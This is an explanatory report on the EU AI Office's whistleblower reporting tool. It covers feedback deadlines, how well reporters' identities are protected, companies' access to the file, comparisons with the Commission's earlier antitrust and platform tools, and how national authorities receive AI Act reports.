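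The engineer should have feedback by 1 December, but accounts differ on what that means. AIWI writes of updates on the "results of investigation", while Pingen writes of feedback on "follow-up measures". Pingen's version is more realistic, because the directive defines feedback as information about the action an authority has taken or plans to take, and the reasons for it. She might read that the AI Office has asked the company for documents, or that it has closed the file because it found no sign of a breach. She should not expect a verdict by then, since an investigation of a large AI company could easily last longer than six months.

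The directive also requires national authorities to tell whistleblowers the final outcome of any investigation their report triggers, under procedures in national law. The AI Office's timetable, as AIWI and Pingen describe it, ends with the feedback. AIWI expects the office to provide updates throughout the process, so whistleblowers may hear more later, but the feedback is the last message with a deadline and may come long before the case ends.

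### What a voluntary commitment lacks

Most of these promises come from the Whistleblower Directive. It requires member states to designate authorities that receive reports, and to make those authorities acknowledge reports, follow them up diligently and give feedback on time. These duties do not bind the AI Office because it is part of the Commission. The AI Office chose to apply the same confidentiality standards, which AIWI calls "unprecedented for EU-level bodies".

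Protection against retaliation does not depend on this choice. The directive also protects people who report breaches to EU bodies, and since August 2026 it has explicitly covered the AI Act. The protection comes from the national laws that implement the directive, so Blueprint for Free Speech was misleading when it wrote that the AI Office's own powers to protect whistleblowers would begin that month. If the company fired the engineer, she would have to take the company to a national court, because the AI Office could not give her the job back.

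The AI Office's voluntary commitment on handling reports is weaker than a legal duty. Suppose 1 December passes and she has had no reply. If she had reported to a national authority and it had not responded within three months, she might have been entitled to go public and keep the directive's protection, as Koivula and Koch explain. It is less clear that no response from the AI Office has the same effect, because the directive sets this deadline for national authorities. It would be safer for her to get legal advice before contacting a journalist.

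The engineer could complain to the European Ombudsman, who examines bad administration by EU institutions. But the Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy, and she would have to give her name, although she could ask for confidential treatment. Someone who is neither an EU citizen nor an EU resident could not complain at all. The EU's courts have sometimes held the Commission to rules it published for its own conduct, so the AI Office's policy may have some legal force. It would take a lawsuit to find out, and suing would be difficult for somebody who wanted to stay anonymous.

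The Commission can also rewrite a voluntary policy more easily than the EU can amend a directive. A future head of the AI Office could lengthen the deadlines without asking the European Parliament.

Before the tool existed, Koivula and Koch expected that people would be able to report directly to EU authorities, but thought that reporting to a national authority, which could then refer the case upwards, would probably give the strongest protections. Their argument still has some force, but the national route adds a step, and if the breach is by a model provider, the national authority could do little except forward the report. The engineer therefore has a fair reason to choose the AI Office, provided she understands that she is relying on its good faith for the timetable.

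### How AIWI judges the tool

AIWI called the launch "excellent news". It described the tool as the world's first whistleblowing channel specifically for AI, and judged it stronger than the Commission's earlier channels for platform law because of the commitment to the directive's confidentiality standards. One limitation it listed was that the AI Office had yet to prove enforcement in practice.

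AIWI contributed expertise while the Commission was drafting the tool's policies and public communication, so it was not a detached observer. It acknowledged that its comments on the tool matched its earlier advice. Blueprint for Free Speech, which also welcomed the tool, had campaigned for a channel of this kind. Both organisations published their views on the day the tool launched, when they could judge its design but not how it worked in practice.

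AIWI's best evidence that the tool is useful is its 2025 survey of people who work at leading AI companies. One respondent said that a dedicated channel would be "extremely valuable" if insiders could be certain that sharing information through it was authorised. Another thought it would make whistleblowing more routine. These comments suggest that some insiders want a clear place to go, but they don't show how many, since AIWI's announcement quotes two people and gives no totals. Insiders who want a channel also may not use it to report their employer.

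AIWI also expects the tool to affect companies that are never reported. It argues that companies will have to tell their employees about the tool, and that the prospect of an outside report will encourage them to improve their internal channels. It says this has happened before in the EU and the US. The mechanism is plausible, because a company would usually prefer to hear about a missing test before its regulator does. For the engineer's employer, the easiest response would be to give her someone independent to tell in June, when the company could still have added the twelfth result to its report.

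AIWI also hopes the tool will serve as a model for other authorities, especially in California, where a law called SB 53 provides for a reporting channel run by the state's attorney general. Blueprint for Free Speech argues that a channel for AI must be comprehensive, accessible and anonymous, with enough staff who understand the technical issues, and that SB 53 falls short of this.

### How many people have used it?

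The Commission has published no figures on the tool's use, so the public does not know how many reports have arrived, how many were within the AI Office's remit, how often officials met their deadlines or whether any report led to an investigation.

The directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on the reports their authorities receive and the investigations that follow, at least where a country collects these figures centrally. The Commission has no similar duty to publish numbers for its own tool. It has reason to be careful with details, since a company that learned of a single report about one of its models might start looking for the author. A yearly total across all companies would carry much less risk, and it would show whether the three people who receive the reports have too much work or almost none.

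## How well is a reporter's identity protected?

The engineer can use the AI Office tool without giving her name, but it is harder to hide her identity from her employer, because the company knows who worked on the twelfth test, who could open the results and who asked awkward questions about them.

### Anonymity, confidentiality, encryption and legal protection

These four terms describe protections against different people, and any one of the protections can fail while the others still work. People often use the terms as if they meant much the same thing.

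| Protection | What it means | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | The AI Office does not know who is reporting | Details in the report that point to one person |
| Confidentiality | The AI Office knows, but does not tell | A leak, a mistake or a legal ground for disclosure |
| Encryption | Outsiders cannot read the report on its way or in storage | An employer that monitors the device she writes on |
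| Legal protection | The employer may not punish her for reporting | A job outside the directive's reach, or retaliation that is hard to prove |

Reporters using the tool can choose to stay anonymous or to give their names confidentially. *Closing information gaps in DMA enforcement* (Hinck and van den Boom, 2025) describes the trade-off for the Commission's Digital Markets Act tool, and the same trade-off applies here. Anonymity makes it easiest to come forward and leaves the authority with no name to leak. However, officials find anonymous information harder to verify and harder to justify relying on. If a reporter gives her name, officials can check that she was in a position to know what she claims, but they then have to protect her identity. The secure inbox reduces the drawbacks of anonymity by letting officials ask anonymous reporters questions.

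Anonymity can also make legal protection harder to use. Hinck and van den Boom note that the directive covers people who report anonymously and are later identified. But before the employer has to justify firing her, the engineer must show that she made a report and then suffered for it. If she reported anonymously and has lost her login for the inbox, she may struggle to show that the report was hers. She should keep the login somewhere safe outside work.

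### What the platform secures

The tool's address, given in Latvijas Banka's notice, shows that it runs on Integrity Line, a commercial whistleblowing platform from the German company EQS Group. AIWI describes the platform as ISO-certified, which means that an auditor has checked it against an international standard, but does not say which one. The usual standard for information security, ISO 27001, covers how an organisation manages its security risks, so a certificate is a good sign but does not prove that nobody can break in.

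Pingen also mentions certified encryption. The European Commission says its Digital Markets Act tool encrypts data both in transit (between the reporter's browser and the server) and at rest (in storage on the server), and the AI Office tool presumably does the same. Someone who intercepts a report on café Wi-Fi or steals a disk from the data centre would get only unreadable data. Whether the host's own staff could read a report depends on who holds the keys, which neither term specifies.

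Encryption does not protect a report from monitoring software on a work laptop, which can record the screen or keyboard before the browser encrypts anything. A personal phone is safer, but not if it is connected to the office network. Encryption hides what a reporter types into a website, but usually not which website she visits. The tool's address contains the words "AI Act" and "whistleblower", so an employer who found it in the network logs could guess why she visited.

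Attachments can also reveal who sent a report. A text document often stores its author's name and the date it was last changed, and a photo can store the phone model and location. Some companies also mark each copy of a sensitive document slightly differently to trace leaks. The engineer can avoid some of these risks, for example by describing a document instead of attaching it. But she cannot alter the company's records, which may show that she opened the results file late on 31 August, the day before she filed her report.

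### How the content of a report narrows the search

Suppose one of the engineer's colleagues at the 400-person company also files a report. Unlike her, he was at the meeting where the team decided what to tell the AI Office.

The details in a report can help a company work out who sent it. Suppose one of a company's 400 employees reports that it left out a test. If he writes only that, any of the 400 might have heard about it and reported it, so a random guess would be right one time in 400. If he attaches the results file, the company can narrow its search to the 40 people who had access to it. If he quotes a remark from a meeting that only six people could have heard, a random guess would be right one time in six.

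Together, the details in a report can narrow the list of suspects further than any one of them would alone. If only four of the six people at the meeting had access to the file, a report that contains both the file and the remark leaves four suspects. If one of those four had argued for including the test, the company would suspect that person first, rightly or wrongly.

He could leave out the quotation and give the file's location instead of a copy. That would widen the group of possible sources again, but the remark may be the best evidence of why the test went missing. Hinck and van den Boom write that with too little information the Commission cannot verify a claim and will not investigate, while too much unique information may reveal the source. A reasonable compromise is to include the remark and tell officials that only six people heard it, so they can use it to understand the case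 without repeating it to the company.

The AI Office's questions can also expose a reporter. If it asks the company for one results file by name, the company will know that somebody talked. Officials could instead request all evaluations of the model from a longer period, for example May to July, and look for the one they need. This would take longer, but the request would look routine, especially if other developers received a similar one.

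### Who may learn the name?

The AI Office promises to ask for a reporter's consent only before sharing identifying information with third parties, and staff elsewhere in the European Commission may not count as third parties. Within the Commission, a reporter therefore relies mainly on the restricted internal access that Pingen describes and on what the Commission calls "documented internal procedures".

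The consent rule follows the Whistleblower Directive, whose confidentiality standard the office chose to adopt. Article 16 of the directive protects the reporter's name and any other information that could directly or indirectly reveal who she is. Luxembourg's whistleblowing office, OSIG, promises the same protection for identifying information. For the colleague in the example, this should cover the remark as well as his name.

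However, Article 16 allows an authority to disclose a reporter's identity without consent where EU or national law requires this for an investigation by national authorities or for court proceedings, including to protect the rights of the accused. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the authority must warn the reporter first unless the warning would endanger the case. Under the privacy statement for its own reporting channel, the European Central Bank similarly may not reveal an informant's identity without explicit consent unless a court order requires it. The AI Office probably cannot promise more than that.

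Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU institutions, does bind the AI Office. The Office must have a lawful basis for using personal data, collect no more than it needs and keep the data secure. If it fails to do so, the engineer can complain to the European Data Protection Supervisor. But the law also lets people she names in her report, such as a manager, ask the Commission what data it holds about them and where the data came from. The Commission can restrict that right to protect an investigation or another person, so her protection here depends on whether officials apply the restriction.

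### What Article 6(4) adds

Under Article 6(4) of the Whistleblower Directive, people who report to EU institutions and bodies qualify for protection on the same conditions as people who report externally to national authorities. An engineer in Paris therefore has the same legal protection from her employer whether she writes to the AI Office or to a French authority.

The two routes still differ in what happens if an official reveals the engineer's name. The directive requires member states to punish people who breach a reporter's confidentiality, but it does not bind the Commission, and Article 6(4) does not change that. If the AI Office revealed her name, she would have to rely on the data protection rules, the Commission's disciplinary procedures or a claim for damages in the EU courts.

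### The accused company's right to see the file

A company that faces a fine has the right to see the evidence against it, which may include the engineer's report. Without that right, her employer might be unable to show that the twelfth test really was faulty.

The Commission has exposed an informant in this way before. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, sent it internal documents about the company's anti-competitive dealings in vitamins and asked it not to reveal his name. Officials later gave Roche copies of some of the documents. Roche worked out that Adams had supplied them, and the Swiss police arrested him. In 1985 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had breached its duty of confidentiality. The court held the Commission liable for only half of Adams's losses, partly because he had not warned officials that the documents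 could identify him.

Hinck and van den Boom trace the protection that EU competition law gives informants to this judgment. The duty came from the EU treaties, which forbid officials to disclose professional secrets, and it still binds the Commission. The engineer can therefore rely on this duty as well as the AI Office's voluntary policy, provided she asks for confidentiality and points out which details would identify her.

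Hinck and van den Boom also cite two 2007 judgments about a steel tube cartel, in which the court accepted that the Commission could use an informant's evidence and still protect their anonymity. The companies could challenge the reliability of such evidence, so it was much more useful when other evidence supported it. The same reasoning probably applies to the AI Act, but no EU court has yet said so.

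Article 75d(2) of the AI Act, added by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), governs access to the file for AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence. The company gets access on negotiated terms, or on terms set by the AI Office if the two sides cannot agree. The right of access excludes "confidential information and internal documents of the AI Office" and other authorities. However, the paragraph does not prevent the office from "disclosing and using information necessary to prove an infringement".

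It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a whistleblower's identity. "Confidential information" could mean anyone's confidential information, or only that of the AI Office and the other authorities. The paragraph separately protects other people's business secrets, but a name is not a business secret. The broader reading seems better, because the Commission already treats an informant's identity as confidential in competition cases.

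The clause about proving an infringement allows officials to disclose a whistleblower's identity but does not require them to. It overrides only the limits in its own paragraph, so data protection law and the duty of professional secrecy still apply. Officials will rarely need to name a whistleblower who gave them a document if they can get the same document from the company and rely on that copy. Disclosure is harder to avoid when the evidence exists only in somebody's memory, such as a manager's spoken order to delete a result. The AI Office might then have to choose between dropping that part of the case and revealing its source.

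### Separate rules for model providers

The engineer's report is about a model, so Article 75d does not apply to it. Fines on model providers come under Article 101 of the AI Act, and the procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They are much more detailed about who sees what:

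- The company has no access to the file until the Commission has sent it preliminary findings.
- After that, the company receives every document the findings mention, but the Commission redacts business secrets and other confidential information.
- A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the company hires and names in advance, can see the whole file without redactions. They may not pass on its contents to the company.
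- In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document even from these advisers, if the likely harm to whoever supplied it outweighs its value to the defence.

The rules repeat the exclusion for confidential information and the clause about proving an infringement. They are similar in substance to Article 75d(2), and they don't expressly address a whistleblower's identity either.

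Outside advisers are a sensible compromise for trade secrets but suit whistleblowers less well. A lawyer can read a rival's figures without the lawyer's client learning them. But few people specialise in testing advanced AI models, so an outside expert who reads the engineer's account of her test may recognise who wrote it. The rules also do not stop the expert from later taking a job at the company, where they would still remember what they read. An expert who does so within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

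Another provision is in tension with the AI Office's promise to ask for consent. People who voluntarily supply documents, as whistleblowers do, "agree that access to those documents and that information may be granted". The two are compatible if agreeing to access does not mean agreeing to be named, in which case the Commission would still remove identifying details or use its exceptional power to withhold the report. The regulation does not specify this, so whistleblowers have good reason to ask officials about it before attaching any documents.

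A short deadline could also cause problems. If someone claims that information is confidential and the Commission disagrees, it must announce that it intends to disclose the information, and that person then has one week to object. An anonymous reporter who doesn't check the inbox that week could miss the deadline. The procedure may not cover a report that arrived before the Commission opened proceedings, because the relevant article concerns information obtained "for the purposes of proceedings" already under way. The engineer can reduce the uncertainty by marking the identifying passages as confidential when she first files.

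She may also have to stay careful for years. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. The company's advisers might therefore not read her 2026 report until the 2030s, when she could be working for one of the company's partners or applying for her old job.

### The draft rules for AI systems

The Commission knew about the missing rule on identity before it adopted the procedure for model providers. In April, Uuk (2026) pointed out in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the draft protected business secrets in detail but did not expressly protect the identity of complainants. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, was concerned that downstream providers might lose access to a model or pay more for it after complaining about its developer.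 He proposed keeping their identity confidential by default and requiring the Commission to give a reasoned decision, weighing the interests on both sides, before disclosing it.

The final regulation of July 2026 did not adopt Uuk's proposal on identity, but it does require outside experts who evaluate models to declare their interests, which he had also requested.

The Commission then had a second chance with the rules for AI systems. On 12 October 2026, it published a draft regulation to implement Articles 75c and 75d, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The draft, too, would give companies access to the file only through outside advisers. The Commission invited comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the regulation before the end of the year.

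The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), dated 19 November, broadly supports the safeguards on access to the file but asks for stronger protection of "third parties providing information to the Commission". That phrase could include both whistleblowers and companies that complain about their suppliers. If the Commission applied Uuk's April proposal to both groups, officials would have to explain in writing why they needed to reveal a source, and the source could try to challenge that decision in court before the company learned her name.

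## What did the Commission's earlier whistleblower tools show?

The Commission has not published any figures on the AI Office tool, but it has run similar tools since 2017. Their record shows what the Commission usually promises whistleblowers and roughly how many people submit reports. It shows much less about whether those reports lead to anything.

### The antitrust tool of 2017

The first of these tools was for competition law and mainly targeted cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. According to Stephan (2017), the Commission had uncovered about two-thirds of all the cartels it found through its leniency programme, which reduces or cancels the fine of a company that confesses. Stephan saw the new tool as an attempt to rely less on that programme.

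Leniency is for companies, and a sales assistant who discovers that her boss is fixing prices cannot apply for it on the company's behalf. From 16 March 2017, she could send the Commission an anonymous message instead. Hinck and van den Boom cite a report that the tool was a response to a 58% fall in leniency applications between 2015 and 2021. The fall can only be part of the explanation, because most of those years came after the tool opened.

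An outside company runs the messaging service. It forwards the text of each message to the Commission without any metadata that could identify the sender, according to the Commission's launch announcement, reposted in WiredGov's *Antitrust* (2017). The sender gets a passcode to read the Commission's questions and reply to them. The AI Office tool's inbox works similarly.

People willing to give their names can phone or email a dedicated team. The European Commission's *Whistleblowers and Informants* page encourages this because named reports are more likely to lead to action. Informants can still ask the Commission not to share their names with anyone else.

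The antitrust tool is open to more people than the AI Office tool. Companies can use it as well as individuals, and they can report their suppliers, customers or competitors. In January 2023 the Commission extended it to unlawful state aid and to breaches of merger law, such as carrying out a merger before the Commission has cleared it ("gun jumping").

When it announced the extension, the Commission said that it received about 100 messages a year through the tool. It also said that the tool had helped it detect unlawful practices earlier and had contributed to successful investigations, according to Competition Intelligence's *European Commission adopts whistleblowing procedure in merger control and state aid cases* (2023). This is encouraging, but the Commission was assessing its own tool, and Hinck and van den Boom note that the success rate is not public. The section on the tool in the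 Commission's competition report for 2023, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2024)115* (2024), describes the wider scope but gives no figures.

A count of a hundred messages does not show how many led to cases. Competition Intelligence mentions a worry that disgruntled employees and competitors with ulterior motives will use the tool. Hinck and van den Boom cite research for the Dutch economics ministry that found most tips to competition authorities, at least in the Netherlands, are not worth investigating.

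### The two platform tools of 2024

On 30 April 2024 the Commission opened two more tools, one for the DSA and one for the DMA.

The DSA tool is for inside information about very large online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. The European Commission's *Securing the Digital Space* page lists content moderation, recommender systems, advertising and the protection of children among the possible subjects. An employee could, for example, send in internal research showing that a recommender system harms teenagers. The tool is not for users who object to a platform deleting their posts, because the Commission does not intervene in individual moderation disputes. Stieffatre's *DMA/DSA, European Commission sets up alert tool to identify ‘harmful’ practices* explains that users can instead complain to the digital services coordinator in their own country.

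The DMA tool is for information about "gatekeepers", the handful of companies, such as Apple and Alphabet, whose platforms other businesses need to reach their customers. The examples of what to report on the European Commission's *Whistleblower tool* page include a gatekeeper ranking its own services above those of its rivals and the use of parity clauses, which stop a business from offering better terms elsewhere. Such a clause could stop a hotel from charging less on its own website than on a booking platform. Current and former employees can use the tool, and so can outsiders such as app developers.

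The table compares these two tools with the AI Office's. "Not stated" means the Commission's page on the tool does not mention the point.

| | DSA tool | DMA tool | AI Office tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes, in transit and at rest | Yes, in transit and at rest | Yes |
| Two-way contact | Not stated | Secure inbox | Secure inbox |
| Time limits | Not stated | No firm deadlines | About a week to acknowledge a report; three months for feedback, or six in exceptional cases |
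| Feedback | Not stated | Possible through the inbox, but not guaranteed | Promised |
| Confidentiality policy | Data protection law for EU institutions | Data protection law for EU institutions | The same law, plus the Whistleblower Directive's standards, which the office adopted voluntarily |
| Reports for another authority | The page directs people with DMA matters to the DMA tool | The page directs people with DSA matters to the DSA tool | The office refers the report, but needs consent to share the reporter's identity |
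| Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide turnover | 6% | 10% | 3% for model providers; 7% for banned practices |

The tools use nearly the same technology. The AI Office's additions were mostly promises about how officials will behave after they receive a report.

Those promises matter more than any certificate. When the platform tools launched, independent certification was supposed to "guarantee the whistleblower's complete confidentiality in all communications with the Commission" (IEU Monitoring, 2024), but no certificate could have stopped the officials who exposed Stanley Adams.

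### Twenty submissions

The DMA tool received 20 submissions in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2025). It was open for eight months of that year, which gives a rate of about 30 a year.

This is far below the antitrust tool's 100 a year, but the antitrust tool covers every industry in the EU, while the DMA applied to only seven companies at the end of 2024. Those seven, however, have a very large number of employees and business users. The total also doesn't show how many submissions came from insiders and how many from rivals, or whether any were useful.

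If people used the AI Office tool at the same rate, the three staff members who receive its reports would get one about every 12 days. They could probably cope with that, unless the reports were very long. This estimate is rough because the AI Act covers many more companies than the DMA, most of them much smaller than Apple.

The Commission's next DMA report, *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), covers 2025 and does not mention the tool. It describes the year's main cases, including those that led to fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, without attributing any to a whistleblower.

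Those two cases cannot have begun with the tool, because the Commission opened them with its first DMA investigations on 25 March 2024, five weeks before the tool existed. An insider may have helped later, but the Commission did not need one to notice the problem. Meta had publicly announced the advertising model that led to its fine, which made users choose between paying and consenting to Meta combining their personal data. Apple was fined for restricting what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and the developers knew about those restrictions because they had to follow them.

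Many breaches of the DMA are visible to the businesses they harm, and some of those businesses have large legal teams. But nobody outside the engineer's company can see that the twelfth test is missing. A whistleblower tool could therefore matter a great deal to the AI Office even if it contributes little to DMA enforcement.

The Commission does not appear to have published even a total number of reports for the DSA tool. Its page says investigations can start from information "obtained or received from reliable sources", which may include whistleblowers, but gives no examples.

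The public record would look the same whether the platform tools worked well or officials ignored most of the reports they received. The Commission has good reason not to reveal that a case started with a whistleblower, and officials can build the case entirely on documents they later demand from the company. The record is therefore little help to somebody deciding whether to risk her job. The figure of 20 shows that the Commission is willing to publish a total for such a tool, which makes it harder to see why the AI Office should not.

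### The case against the DMA tool

Hinck and van den Boom, competition lawyers at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, welcome the DMA tool as a first step but doubt that it will persuade many people to come forward. They are mainly concerned about businesses that depend on a gatekeeper, such as Epic Games, the developer of Fortnite. Apple banned Epic from the App Store after Epic had fought it in court and cooperated with the authorities, and many people saw the ban as retaliation. A smaller developer might not survive such a ban.

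Hinck and van den Boom argue that anonymity is not enough for informants, and a shorter version of their argument compares the tool to "a black hole". Informants take a real risk with few assurances: the Commission has no duty to follow up, has not explained how much evidence it needs, and offers them no role in the case and no reward.

They also give the best reply to their own criticism when they note that the DMA is supposed to be fast. The EU adopted it partly because competition cases against large platforms took so long. The Commission opened its investigation into Google's shopping service in 2010 and fined the company in 2017, but the final judgment came only in 2024. If every informant could read the file, demand a hearing and appeal, DMA cases might take as long. Wide discretion also lets officials drop weak reports and spend their time on strong ones.

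This is a good argument against giving informants a formal role in proceedings, but a poor one against answering them. An official can write "we have read your report and will not pursue it" in a few minutes without delaying the investigation of the company. The AI Office seems to have accepted this distinction, since it promised to reply by certain dates but kept its discretion over whether to investigate.

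### Which objections apply to the AI Office tool?

The AI Office has gone furthest in answering the objection about follow-up. Article 27 of the DMA gives the Commission full discretion over what to do with information from third parties, but the AI Office has promised feedback by a fixed date. It could keep that promise by saying only that it will take no action, but even that would help the engineer, who could then stop waiting and consider her other options.

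The objection about evidence still stands, because the AI Office describes what people may report but not how much proof it needs before it acts. Hinck and van den Boom want the Commission to publish standards for when it must follow up on a report and when it can dismiss one. A strict threshold could deter useful reports, since an engineer might decide she had too little evidence when officials already had the rest. It would be less risky for the AI Office to describe a few invented reports and explain which it would pursue, while leaving itself free to depart from those examples. For now, potential whistleblowers can ask it for advice before they report, which partly makes up for the lack of guidance.

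The AI Office's commitments do not give whistleblowers any procedural rights either. In competition cases, a complainant with a close enough interest can take part in the proceedings and give its views, even if the Commission keeps its identity confidential. A whistleblower who uses the AI Office tool can answer questions through the inbox, but has no say in any proceedings that follow.

This matters less for most AI insiders than for the businesses Hinck and van den Boom have in mind. An app developer has a commercial interest in the remedy, because a badly designed one can leave it no better off. Hinck and van den Boom point out that Google's changes after the shopping case made the complainants worse off. The engineer mainly wants the AI Office to know about the twelfth test. She doesn't need access to her employer's file for that, and a formal role would make it harder to hide who she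 is.

Of the two objections about rewards, the one about leniency hardly applies to AI. Leniency works because each member of a cartel fears that another will confess first. A company that hides a test result on its own has no partner that might confess first. Leniency would not help the engineer either, because the fine for the breach would fall on her company.

A reward for individuals is different, and the AI Office does not offer one. The engineer could lose a very well-paid job and struggle to find another in a small industry, and legal protection may not fully make up for that. A reward could change her decision. It could also attract weak reports from people hoping for money, and give companies a reason to question a whistleblower's motives. On balance, the lack of a reward seems a real weakness of the AI Office tool, because its most valuable users have so much to lose.

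Hinck and van den Boom's last main objection is that the Whistleblower Directive does not suit businesses that depend on a platform. Most of the directive's examples of retaliation are things an employer does to an employee, such as withholding a promotion. A platform can hurt a business less visibly, by changing its ranking algorithm or its terms for a whole group of users. Such retaliation is hard to establish, even with the burden of proof on the platform.

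The AI Office tool largely avoids this problem because it is aimed at people who work for or with AI companies. If the engineer's employer dismisses her, that is the kind of retaliation the directive describes. The objection still applies to the start-up that built its hiring tool on another company's model. If the developer raised its prices for a thousand customers at once, the start-up might suspect its report was the reason but be unable to prove it.

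Hinck and van den Boom also propose that national competition authorities act as the first point of contact for DMA informants. Local businesses may already know these authorities, and the authorities could filter out weak reports before they reach the Commission. Hinck and van den Boom acknowledge that an informant willing to give her name may have to trust two institutions with it instead of one, but they think the benefits outweigh this risk. The risk probably matters more for a report about a general-purpose model, because only a few people may have worked on a test.

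## How do national authorities receive AI Act reports?

The national authority that receives a report of an AI Act breach may not be the one that enforces the Act, because two EU laws require each member state to name authorities for different purposes. For example, a call centre might buy software that listens to its staff and scores how cheerful they sound. This falls under the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, which a national authority enforces against the employer. If an HR assistant sees the scores and wants to report them, the office that takes her report may not be able to inspect the call centre.

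### Two laws, two sets of authorities

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to name its market surveillance authorities, including the one that serves as the single point of contact. The European Commission explains that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to these authorities. However, Article 70 does not require them to run a confidential channel for insiders.

That duty comes from the Whistleblower Directive. Articles 11 to 14 set out how the authorities that a state designates for external reports must work:

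- The channel must be independent, and staff without authorisation must have no access to it.
- The assistant can report in writing or orally, and she can ask for a meeting in person.
- Trained staff handle the report. If it reaches somebody else at the authority by mistake, that person must forward it unchanged and keep her identity secret.
- The authority can skip the usual seven-day acknowledgement if she asks it to or if a letter might expose her.
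- An authority with too many reports may deal with the serious ones first, but it still owes the others feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.
- The authority may close a case if the breach is clearly minor, but it must tell her why.
- Its website must explain how to report and who qualifies for protection, and it must review its procedures at least every three years.

The directive lets each country decide whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. Someone can write to the AI Office without giving a name, but their national authority may not have to accept a report made that way.

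A state can give both jobs to the same body. It can also send all whistleblowers to a general office that has no role under the AI Act. That office must then pass the assistant's report to a body that can act on it, but there is no fixed deadline.

### How many states have named their AI authorities?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance and notifying authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute, nine of the 27 had named both by 17 June 2026: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. The remaining six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had named neither.

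Germany has since joined the nine, so the total is now at least ten. It may be higher, because several other countries had bills under way. Poland's lower house, for example, passed one on 11 June.

Other counts differ because they measure different things. ECO's *Portugal is not alone* reported in September 2025 that only seven states had named a regulator. By March 2026 the Commission's public list of single points of contact had eight entries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Italy was the only state on it that was not among ECO's seven. According to the Commission's list, three of the eight entries (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) were still awaiting final adoption at home. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) used a stricter test and found that only four of 21 countries surveyed had a national AI law in force in June.

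Even a country that passes these tests may not have chosen a supervisor for every part of the AI Act. Denmark was among the four countries counted by Cullen International and the nine counted by the Future of Life Institute, because of a 2025 law. But when the transparency duties took effect in August 2026, the Danish government had not yet decided who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill to settle this had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

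This is probably because the 2025 law covers only the rules that already applied at the time, including the bans. If so, the HR assistant would have an authority in Copenhagen to report to, but a colleague who wanted to report an unlabelled deepfake would not. Danish companies also dislike the situation. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry told the same reporters that companies can't postpone compliance until the next parliamentary year, so they should be able to expect advice from an authority.

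The Commission may start infringement proceedings against states that missed the deadline. This might make a late government comply sooner, but it would do little for someone who needs to file a report this month.

### Who would handle the report in five countries?

The table shows where the HR assistant's report could go. The French and Dutch arrangements for investigating it were still proposals in June 2026, and Spain had not yet passed its full law. The columns on receiving reports are based on each country's whistleblower law.

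| Country | Who takes in the report? | Who can investigate, or would under the bill? | Are anonymous reports possible? | How does the report get across? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal Office of Justice, in most fields | Bundesnetzagentur and some sector authorities | The office should process them but need not provide an anonymous channel | The office can hand the case to the competent authority |
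| Ireland | The regulator listed for the field, or the Protected Disclosures Commissioner | 15 existing bodies | Yes, but the recipient decides whether to follow them up | The Commissioner finds a suitable regulator |
| Netherlands | Authorities listed in the whistleblower law, including the Data Protection Authority | Ten sector authorities (proposed) | The law left this to later rules | A recipient that isn't competent forwards the report |
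| France | Authorities listed by field in a decree, or the Defender of Rights | Existing sector authorities (proposed) | Yes | The Defender of Rights directs it to the right authority |
| Spain | Independent Authority for Whistleblower Protection, or a regional equivalent | The AI supervisory agency, AESIA, and sector authorities | Yes | The whistleblower authority can refer it |

Germany most clearly separates market surveillance from receiving whistleblower reports. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced on 29 July that it had become the country's market surveillance authority, single point of contact and complaints point for the AI Act. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gave these powers to the agency, which already regulated telecoms and energy networks. Germany's general whistleblower office is at the Federal Office of Justice, which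 has no power to inspect an AI system.

Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act mainly protects people who use a designated reporting office, inside the company or outside it. The Bundesnetzagentur's complaints point may seem the obvious place for the HR assistant's report, since the agency can investigate, but if she complained there and her employer then fired her, she might first have to argue about whether the Act covered her. It would be safer to report to the Federal Office of Justice and ask it to hand the case over. The Act also allows the Office to contact the call centre, so she should ask it not to.

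The German example also shows that naming an AI authority doesn't automatically connect it to whistleblower law. An early draft of the AI legislation contained a separate amendment to the Whistleblower Protection Act to implement Article 87. Without such an amendment, a country could have a working AI regulator and a working whistleblower office, and a court could still have to decide whether whistleblower law covered a report about AI.

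Spain also separates the jobs. It set up AESIA in 2023, before the AI Act was final, but its Independent Authority for Whistleblower Protection only began work in September 2025. Spanish law expressly allows anonymous reports and gives the authority ten working days to decide whether to admit one, so the assistant would at least learn quickly whether hers would be examined.

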